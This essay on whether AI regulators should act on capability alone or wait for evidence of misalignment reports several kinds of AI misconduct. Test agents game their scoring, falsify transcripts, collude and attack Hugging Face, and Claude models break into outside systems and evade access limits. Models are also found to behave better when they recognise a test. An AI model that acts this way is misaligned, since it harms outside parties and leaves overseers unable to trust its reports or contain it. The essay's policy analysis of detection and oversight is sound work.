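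### Promising a strict standard and then dropping it

Developers can also lose credibility by withdrawing their own promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it stopped guaranteeing an acceptable level of risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He agreed with TIME magazine that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

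Mowshowitz valued the old safety levels because Anthropic would have had to meet them, even when this proved expensive, or admit that it hadn't. Now the company has to make a strong argument, and it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz no longer treats its "commitments" as binding and reads them as plans that it may change at any time. A company risks this loss of credibility when it drops a standard, and here it happened even though Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic generally cared about safety.

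Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, disliked the policy change at first but came to defend most of it. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its own standard in time. It could pause, as it had promised, and fall behind. It could use an escape clause in the old policy, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

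The escape clause, which was in a footnote, had since the policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise was therefore never as firm as many people believed. But Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic let the public think it was binding. Given the clause, Anthropic seems to have oversold its promise from the start more than it broke it.

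Anthropic's defenders also argue that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. After weakening those consequences, Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. This is what we would expect if the defenders were right, but the company had also rewritten the threshold, and critics can fairly reply that it is easy to admit meeting a threshold when little follows from it.

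Williams and Freund accepted that the change had costs. Other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A real pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and Williams and Freund did not expect a published risk report to have the same effect.

A regulator that demanded worst-case alignment assurance could end up in the same position. If it waived the standard when the first valuable model failed, people who feared the model would feel betrayed, and critics who thought the standard excessive would conclude they had been right. Enforcing a weaker rule would damage the regulator's credibility less.

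### Calling it insurance in advance

A government could present a capability-only trigger as a form of insurance. Homeowners rarely accuse their insurer of a false alarm when their house doesn't burn down. If the government expected one model in 20 to be dangerous, it could say so at the outset, and a run of harmless models would then match its forecast.

Experiments give this idea some support. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, people played a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss or take the risk. Unqualified advice to pay was vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because it sounded more certain than it was. Stating the probability of a loss was more effective at persuading people to pay, and combining advice with a probability captured most of the benefits of both. The paper found little evidence that explaining how the advice was derived could replace the probability. This is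 a problem for AI regulators, who have no well-tested number to give and could also damage their credibility by making one up. They could publish a range and explain how they arrived at it.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recommends presenting volcano alerts as signs of increased risk, because people lose patience fastest with alerts that sound like yes-or-no predictions. It also notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, in the Caribbean, to have been justified, although the feared eruption never came. Failures to warn at other volcanoes, including Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, brought lasting criticism.

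A regulator should also announce in advance what would lead it to relax the rule. A blind trial might be a better test than a year without a catastrophe, which would prove too little. To pass, auditors might have to find at least 95 of 100 models with planted hidden aims, including models as capable as those under the rule, and wrongly accuse very few harmless models. The rule could also expire on a fixed date unless the government renewed it. Companies would then know what research could get the rule relaxed, and officials could relax it without seeming to admit that the original warning was wrong.

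Careful wording does not always protect a warning's credibility. In 2019 OpenAI admitted its uncertainty, set a date for a review and released GPT-2 in stages, but people still remember a claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Independent confirmation may work better. Coastal residents in South Carolina checked the governor's orders against the Weather Channel, and Newport wants a similar check on AI companies. Government testing institutes and outside evaluators such as METR could provide it, since they do not profit when a model's apparent danger makes it seem impressive.

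## What harm could come from waiting for evidence of misalignment?

If a rule waits for evidence of misalignment, a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe before anyone has grounds to stop it. Such a rule raises few false alarms, so it does little damage to a regulator's credibility, but it works only if the first misbehavior anyone notices is mild enough to survive. AI agents misbehaved in this way several times in 2026, and their developers responded. But Anthropic overlooked one break-in by its own model for about seven months, and admitted that it had recognised an acceleration in its research only afterwards.

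### Four steps that all have to succeed

An evidence-based trigger protects people from a dangerous model only if four steps succeed in a row. The model's misalignment has to show itself in something the model does. Someone has to detect it. They have to recognise how serious it is while there is still time to prevent a catastrophe. Then somebody with authority over the model has to act. If the probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones succeeded, then

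P(trigger works) = P(it shows) × P(someone detects it) × P(they recognise it in time) × P(someone acts)

The product falls quickly even when every step is fairly reliable, as these illustrative figures show.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all four succeed | Share of dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 4% |
| 95% | 81% | 19% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 80% | 41% | 59% |

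For the trigger to miss only one dangerous model in 100, each step would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time. The trigger also can't succeed more often than its weakest step. If scheming produces detectable evidence in only one case in five, the trigger will catch at most 20% of scheming models, however good the investigators are.

The table assumes a single warning, but a model may give several. If it misbehaves three times, and each occasion has an independent 66% chance of leading to action, the chance that nobody acts is only about 4%. An evidence-based trigger therefore suits a model that makes many small, visible mistakes before it can do great harm, but not one whose first visible misbehaviour is the catastrophe. Repeated warnings also help less if they would all be missed for the same reason, such as a monitor that never checks the place where the misbehaviour happens.

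### Models that recognise tests

Developers run alignment tests to detect misalignment while it is still harmless. The tests can give misleading results if models recognise them and behave better as a result, and research from 2025 found that models did both to some extent.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real conversation, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an AI agent using tools to carry out a task, the kind of work where sabotage would matter most.

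A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at noticing tests.

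Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor, according to its system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with each release. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

This means that test results probably understate how often models misbehave, by an amount nobody can yet measure, though it doesn't show that a current model is hiding dangerous aims. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic named this possible understatement as a limitation of its own safety case, since its models might recognise tests more often than it believes. It also warned that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

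### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents were plainly misaligned. On the 8th, OpenAI began a set of cybersecurity tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the 13th, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

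The trouble began mostly with agents whose tasks were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. These agents looked for ways to cheat, then worked together to fool the scoring software. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents divided some of them up and passed them on. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments so that the group could learn from the results.

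The attack grew out of this project. The main motive seems to have been learning how the scoring worked, not stealing the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks.

So a very large act of misalignment came from the ordinary goal of getting a good score, without any agent needing a secret long-term plan. The incident also depended on some tasks being impossible by accident. If every task had been possible, many of the same agents might have had no reason to cheat, and OpenAI might have seen much less misconduct from the same models.

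The agents also researched ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The agents seem to have meant to deceive the scorer, but a false transcript can mislead an investigator just as well. An evidence-based trigger relies heavily on such records, so it may be weakest against agents that are good at tampering with them.

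Even without tampering, there was too much evidence for people to read. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their data also omitted a small fraction of the activity.

There were signs of trouble before the attack. OpenAI started the investigation period on 26 June to include activity leading up to it, and had also disclosed incidents during training. The training incidents were outside METR's remit, so its report doesn't establish whether a faster response to them would have prevented the attack.

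By September, developers could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Researchers expected that better security alone would not prevent containment failures as agents became more capable.

### The break-in that Anthropic missed

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic responded with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 of its own transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reported that the search had found incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

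That search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

Because of the delay, when Anthropic argued in February that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, it did not know that an early version had broken into a real organisation's system the month before. METR suspected at the time that Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour, and it was right, at least about the early version. A rule that tightened requirements only after someone found evidence of misalignment would not have tightened them then, even though the evidence was already in Anthropic's files.

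Part of what Claude did has a fairly innocent explanation. In all four cases, the testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Attacking a target that it had good reason to think was simulated doesn't show much malice. The usual worry about tests is that a model will behave well because it thinks it is being tested, but these cases show that the same belief can also lead it to do real damage.

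Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, although a scan for internet access would miss sabotage that stayed inside the company. Claude might also share some blind spots with the models whose work it reviewed.

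In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required payment or permission, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

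Misalignment may get harder to detect as AI does more of the work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned, in the filing for its share offering, that it might "lose visibility across certain processes" as it used Claude to speed up its own research. The company plans to record its critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, including those from AI systems. That should help if the searching systems are trustworthy.

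### An acceleration recognised afterwards

Even someone who detects a warning can be slow to understand it. Anthropic's attempts to measure its own pace of research are an example, although they concern capability and not misalignment. The company was watching for an acceleration, had better data on it than anyone else, and had written a policy that depended on whether one was happening.

In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February report on automated research for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its policy. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above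 two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the measurements. METR thought the public wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

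METR also ran a broader study from August to October, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and about 15 staff members. Its main benchmark analysis found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

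Most of the METR team settled on a twofold speed-up, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or three. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Readers can't check some of the evidence they relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

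Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the published version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she also worked out how much AI must be helping the researchers. A simple version of her argument starts with two equal sources of progress, computing power and better algorithms, each contributing one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Suppose also that

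rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling that rate with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range was four to nine times, but she raised her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their work about 12 times. That figure is close enough to Cotra's to make hers more credible, though METR treated the poll as very loose evidence and people tend to judge their own productivity poorly.

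Few people outside the company could have seen this happening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the lasting change appears when unreleased models are included. It also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

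In the first version of its filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. Zinner connects the admission to the filing's statement that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark can show faster progress only once a better model exists, and by then the research that produced it is finished.

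This weakness also affects capability-only triggers if they depend on measured results. Anthropic's policy avoids it by allowing the company to act on a forecast, as it did when it announced in November that it had met the threshold. A developer can forecast a capability by extending a trend, but nobody has a comparable trend for predicting when a model will be found to be scheming. A developer therefore can't easily apply an evidence-based trigger early.

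Faster progress also makes every delay riskier. Seven months passed before anyone discovered Claude's January break-in. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they advanced as much in those seven months as they previously would have in 14. A pace of investigation that was fast enough in 2024 could therefore be too slow now.

### Equally misaligned but more capable agents

Amodei's worry about the next 6 to 12 months stems from both the attack on Hugging Face and this acceleration. In September he described the agents as a fanatically devoted collective that attacked targets unrelated to its task and sacrificed members for the group. He thinks they did little damage because their abilities were limited, not because they showed restraint. A later group with the same disposition and greater ability could cause a catastrophe, such as the internet takeover he fears.

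The argument requires only that alignment improves more slowly than capability, or that one developer fails to apply what the others have learned. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

His forecast could still be too pessimistic. It largely holds misalignment constant as ability grows, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both put a great deal of work into alignment and containment since July. Defenders will also have stronger models. The July agents were trying to get a better test score, which is very different from trying to control the internet, and they might have stopped once they learned how the scorer worked. But a group that would break into an outside company for clues about a test might do much worse things for a bigger reward.

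In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If she is right, the calculation with three separate warnings is too optimistic, because people would get only one clear warning and would have to recognise it and act on it.

### The case for waiting

The incidents of 2026 are also the best evidence that an evidence-based trigger can work. Agents misbehaved visibly, developers and outside investigators found out, and the damage was limited. OpenAI then paused some of its training and strengthened its safeguards, without a catastrophe happening first.

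OpenAI's disclosure of the evidence led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI also let outside researchers in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. METR considered this an excellent precedent.

Developers can also learn from an incident what to fix. A capability threshold might have shown that OpenAI's agents were good at hacking, which OpenAI already knew. The attack showed that supposedly isolated agents could find one another, that impossible tasks encouraged them to cheat, and that they would tamper with records. OpenAI could act on each of these findings. A developer that must prove alignment without knowing what has gone wrong may spend its effort on the wrong danger.

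Waiting for evidence also puts the burden on developers whose models have done something wrong. If most misalignment is as easy to notice as it was in July, waiting would avoid many false positives at fairly little risk.

But these successes came from cases that somebody found. A model that successfully hid its misalignment would not appear in the record, so we can't use the record to estimate how often the trigger fails. The agents at OpenAI were also far from subtle, since hundreds of them coordinated on a shared message board and left tens of thousands of messages there. Detecting them is weak evidence that developers would detect one careful model.

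The response was also much slower than the attack. The agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July. Their activity wound down the next day after many of their runs ended, for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI disclosed the break-in nine days later, and the independent report came out on 26 August. This was quick for such a complex investigation, but if the agents had been able to do irreversible damage, they would have finished long before anyone recommended a pause.

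Whether anyone acts also depends heavily on the companies, which hold most of the evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Outside evaluators need their cooperation. METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. A government that waits for evidence may therefore be relying on a company to volunteer information that could seriously harm its own interests.

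### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI capabilities can advance quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Officials may therefore have to risk either adopting an unnecessary measure or acting too late.

The report's first edition, from January 2025, pointed to two ways of easing the dilemma. Some frameworks trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, much like evidence-based triggers. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, much like safety case requirements. Neither approach removes the dilemma, because the first can react too late and the second can require evidence that nobody can produce.

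*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that good policy needs evidence, but argues that waiting to meet an excessively high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. As a result, there can be plenty of evidence about minor problems and almost none about the worst ones.

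They also compared calls for more evidence about AI with the arguments over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when industries used the same demand to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair reason to question the motives of people who ask for more evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that all of them are stalling. By 1965 there was already substantial evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas nobody has observed a model that is hiding a plan for catastrophe. But waiting is more dangerous with AI in one respect. Smoking killed people gradually, so evidence accumulated along with the deaths during each year of delay, while a scheming model might cause no deaths and produce no evidence until it acted.

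Casper and colleagues wanted governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and did not conclude that developers should have to prove alignment in advance. They listed 15 aims for such rules, including registering models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These requirements could apply to every capable model at a fairly low cost, since a harmless model could comply without waiting for a proof that nobody can give. They would also make an evidence-based trigger more reliable, because someone would be more likely to detect a problem and understand it in time.

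How much such rules would help depends on the kind of misalignment. Suppose they raise the chances of detection and timely recognition from 80% to 95% each, and that someone acts 90% of the time. The chance that the trigger works then rises from 55% to 77% for a model whose misalignment shows 95% of the time, but only from about 12% to 16% for a schemer whose misalignment shows 20% of the time.

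## When do the costs of acting early exceed the costs of waiting?

Acting early costs more than waiting when models with clean records are very unlikely to be dangerous, when the requirement removes little of the risk, or when it lasts so long that its cost exceeds the harm it could prevent. A short formula, simplified for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows how these conditions trade off. It omits several factors that economists' models of delay include.

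### Where the two triggers differ

Suppose a capability-only trigger and an evidence-based trigger impose the same requirement on a capable model, such as a hold until the developer makes a safety case. If tests or incidents flag the model, it faces the requirement under either trigger. If the model has a clean record, it faces the requirement only under the capability-only trigger. The comparison therefore depends on how often capable models with clean records are dangerous.

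Let p be the chance that a capable model is dangerously misaligned. Let s be the chance that evidence against a dangerous model appears and somebody acts on it in time, and f the chance that the tests wrongly flag a harmless one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a model with a clean record is dangerous is

q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Now let K be the cost of the requirement and L the loss from a catastrophe. Let r be the share of the risk that the requirement removes, after subtracting any risk that displacement adds elsewhere. The capability-only trigger is the better rule when

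q × r × L > K

Among 1,000 capable models, 50 are dangerous if p = 5%. If s = 60%, the tests catch 30 of these and miss 20. If f = 10%, they also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 harmless models and clear the other 855. The tests therefore clear 875 models in total, of which 20, or about 2.3%, are dangerous. If r = 50%, imposing the requirement on all 875 prevents ten catastrophes, which is worthwhile if one catastrophe costs more than about 88 times as much as one requirement.

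If s is 95%, the evidence misses only 2.5 dangerous models in the 1,000. Then q is about 0.29%, and the loss has to be about 690 times the cost. The table gives this multiple for other values, with f kept at 10% and r at 50%. The 12% column uses roughly the earlier figure for a schemer whose misalignment shows only one time in five.

| Chance that a capable model is dangerous | Evidence works 12% of the time | 60% | 95% |
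|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 450 | 3,600 |
| 5% | 41 | 88 | 690 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 150 |

Two people can accept the formula and still disagree by a factor of about 350 over how large a loss, relative to the cost, justifies acting early. The loss must be very large for someone who thinks dangerous models are rare and usually easy to detect, but only ten times the cost for someone who thinks they are common and well hidden.

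The false-alarm rate has only a modest effect on the multiple. If the tests wrongly flagged half of all harmless models instead of a tenth, the multiple would fall from 88 to about 50, because the evidence-based trigger would lose some of its advantage by imposing many of the same needless holds as the capability-only trigger.

A six-week hold might cost about $1 billion, roughly the sum of the earlier estimates for lost revenue and users' lost time. With s at 60%, the hold is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than about $88 billion. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would exceed that threshold, with damage in the hundreds of billions. If the damage were $300 billion, the hold would prevent an average of $3.4 billion in losses. With s at 95%, it would prevent only about $0.4 billion, which is less than the hold costs.

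The formula in this form is not much use for human extinction. Almost any sum of money is small compared with that loss, so almost any requirement passes, even if q is tiny. The formula becomes informative again only if it also counts lives lost because of delay.

### When the requirement backfires or never ends

Displacement can make r negative. In the earlier example of two companies, a rule that covered only the careful one raised total risk by 25%, so r was −25%. A larger loss makes such a rule worse, so no loss is large enough to justify it. A small positive r is nearly as bad. If displacement cuts r from 50% to 10%, the multiple rises from 88 to about 440.

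A standard that nobody can meet causes a different problem. Its cost grows every week, but it can never remove more than all of the risk. If a hold costs k per week, the longest one worth starting lasts

q × r × L / k

weeks. With a $300 billion catastrophe, s at 60%, and a cost of $1 billion every six weeks, that is about 21 weeks. The hold has to halve the risk by then. If the developer has learned nothing and releases the model anyway, it has paid for the delay and still faces the original risk. It can't justify continuing by pointing to what it has already spent, either.

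### The value of keeping a choice open

The formula treats the decision as final, but a developer that withholds a model today can still release it next month, whereas it cannot undo a catastrophe. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this kind of choice in 1974, using the example of land that an owner could preserve or develop. Fisher restated the argument in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

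There are two periods, and development is permanent. Nobody knows in the first period whether the land will be worth more preserved or developed, but everyone finds out at the start of the second. An owner who waits can then choose whichever is better. The extra value of being able to respond to the news is

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E means the expected value and both terms refer to benefits in the second period. This option value is never negative, and it does not depend on disliking risk. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average misses it entirely, which Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done.

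Suppose releasing an AI model is worth 10 units if it is harmless and −100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 4.5 units on average. If waiting would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could release it only if it is harmless, which is worth 9.5 units on average. Waiting would therefore add 5 units, before subtracting any loss from the delay. If waiting would instead provide a test that catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, it would add only about 2 units. The developer should wait for the test if the delay loses less than that.

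Waiting for a test result has no option value if the test is too weak to change the decision. Suppose the test catches only 12% of dangerous models and, out of 1,000 models, flags six dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. On these figures, even a flagged model is worth releasing, so the test never changes the decision. This matches the OECD's account of option value, which requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Holding back a model that may be scheming therefore needs to come with research that produces better evidence, because repeating tests the model already passes has little value.

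CGO's *Regulatory real options* argues that decisions to regulate are hard to reverse because governments rarely remove rules. If so, a government might do well to wait before it regulates. The argument has some force against a permanent ban. But unlike extinction, a bad law is reversible, even if a legislature takes years to repeal it.

### Does time teach anything, or only use?

Economists have since applied the idea to AI, and they disagree about how people learn whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case sectors that have adopted it suffer damage in proportion to its abilities, and some can't switch back.

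In their model, people learn simply by watching time pass. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance of arriving each year, λ, however many sectors have adopted the technology. After t quiet years,

odds of a disaster = initial odds × e^(−λt)

In the worked example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and the disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back.

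The best policy is to adopt slowly, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and to speed up as confidence grows. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. A better technology calls for a longer wait here because its potential damage grows with its abilities. Most of its benefit also lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

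These figures are examples, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The assumption that years without incident are evidence of safety also fits scheming poorly, since a scheming AI may be waiting for an opportunity to act.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, a harm shows itself only if people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely to show. There are two periods. Let b be the benefit of full use in each period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If people can stop using it after finding harm, full use in the first period is worthwhile when

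b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

When b = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.9, people who can't learn from using the technology should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If using it reveals whether it is harmful, they should accept a chance of up to about 17%, because they can stop after a bad first period or continue with confidence after a good one.

More caution is warranted if adoption is permanent. With the same numbers, immediate full use is then best only when the chance of harm is below about 5.5%. At 10%, the best choice is to start at half scale, which gives an even chance of discovering a harm while limiting irreversible damage.

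Evidence from 2026 gives some support to each assumption. METR's reviewers found weeks of public use the most reassuring evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, as Gans would expect. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so developers can also learn a good deal without releasing a model, though they do need to run it. A rule that forbids internal testing as well as release would prevent both kinds of learning.

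### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot undo the scaling. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it keeps a larger share of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

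The proposed solution is a cap on how far the firm may scale at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose given its own information, and revises it as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing while it stays under the cap. If it scales more slowly than the cap allows, society benefits too, because a firm that likes risk more than society does would hold back only for a good reason.

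Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences their model allows. When there are finitely many levels of technology, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon. With taxes and fixed penalties, the regulator may no longer want to enforce them once circumstances change.

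Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), argues that scientists and private laboratories are the best placed to learn about a technology's harms but have little incentive to report them truthfully, because they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it. This is a serious weakness in an evidence-based trigger that relies on a company's own disclosures.

This kind of speed limit resembles OpenAI's proposed limits, which would loosen as safeguards improve. But the proof concerns one firm, so it leaves out displacement, and a regulator couldn't use it to decide where to set the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause "seems premature", partly because people learned so much from further scaling. A cap set in 2023 would have needed frequent revision to avoid stopping that learning.

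### Risks on both sides of precaution

Lawyers have argued about the same trade-off under the name of the precautionary principle. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* traces the principle through at least 14 international documents of widely varying strictness. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 held that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential harms. The milder Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage.

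Applied to AI, the first version is close to requiring proof on the basis of capability alone. The second also lets a government act before anyone has found a misaligned model, but the government has to consider what the measure costs and how much risk it removes.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the mild version of the precautionary principle but objects to the strong one. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids the regulation. Holding back an AI model may delay a medical treatment or leave a software flaw for criminals to find. A regulator that applied the strong version consistently could neither allow the model nor hold it back.

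A defender of strict rules can reply that the two risks are not equal, because one may be permanent and worldwide. Sunstein (2006) largely accepts this point in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, and he supports special precautions against worst cases. For AI, such an option might be monitoring, secure model weights, or a tested way to shut a system down. These are much cheaper than a long hold and still allow one later.

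Some philosophers also object that the precautionary principle cannot guide choices between actions because it conflicts with accepted standards of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* argues that this objection rests on premises we should reject. Even if the principle is coherent, however, it does not specify how much delay a regulator should accept.

Other industries use numerical risk thresholds to decide when to act. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these thresholds, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking cost into account. An AI regulator could borrow this structure, though its risk estimates would be far less reliable. It would still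 have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Koessler and colleagues consider these value judgements that regulators are best placed to make.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures both sides in years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing. Their average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, the launch still raises life expectancy when

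(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

A more useful calculation compares launching now with launching later, after more safety work, rather than with never launching. About one in 40 people dies during each year of waiting. If a launch today carries a 20% risk, waiting a year raises life expectancy only if it brings the risk down to about 18% or lower. On the same assumptions, halving the 2.3% risk from the earlier example would justify waiting up to about 24 weeks.

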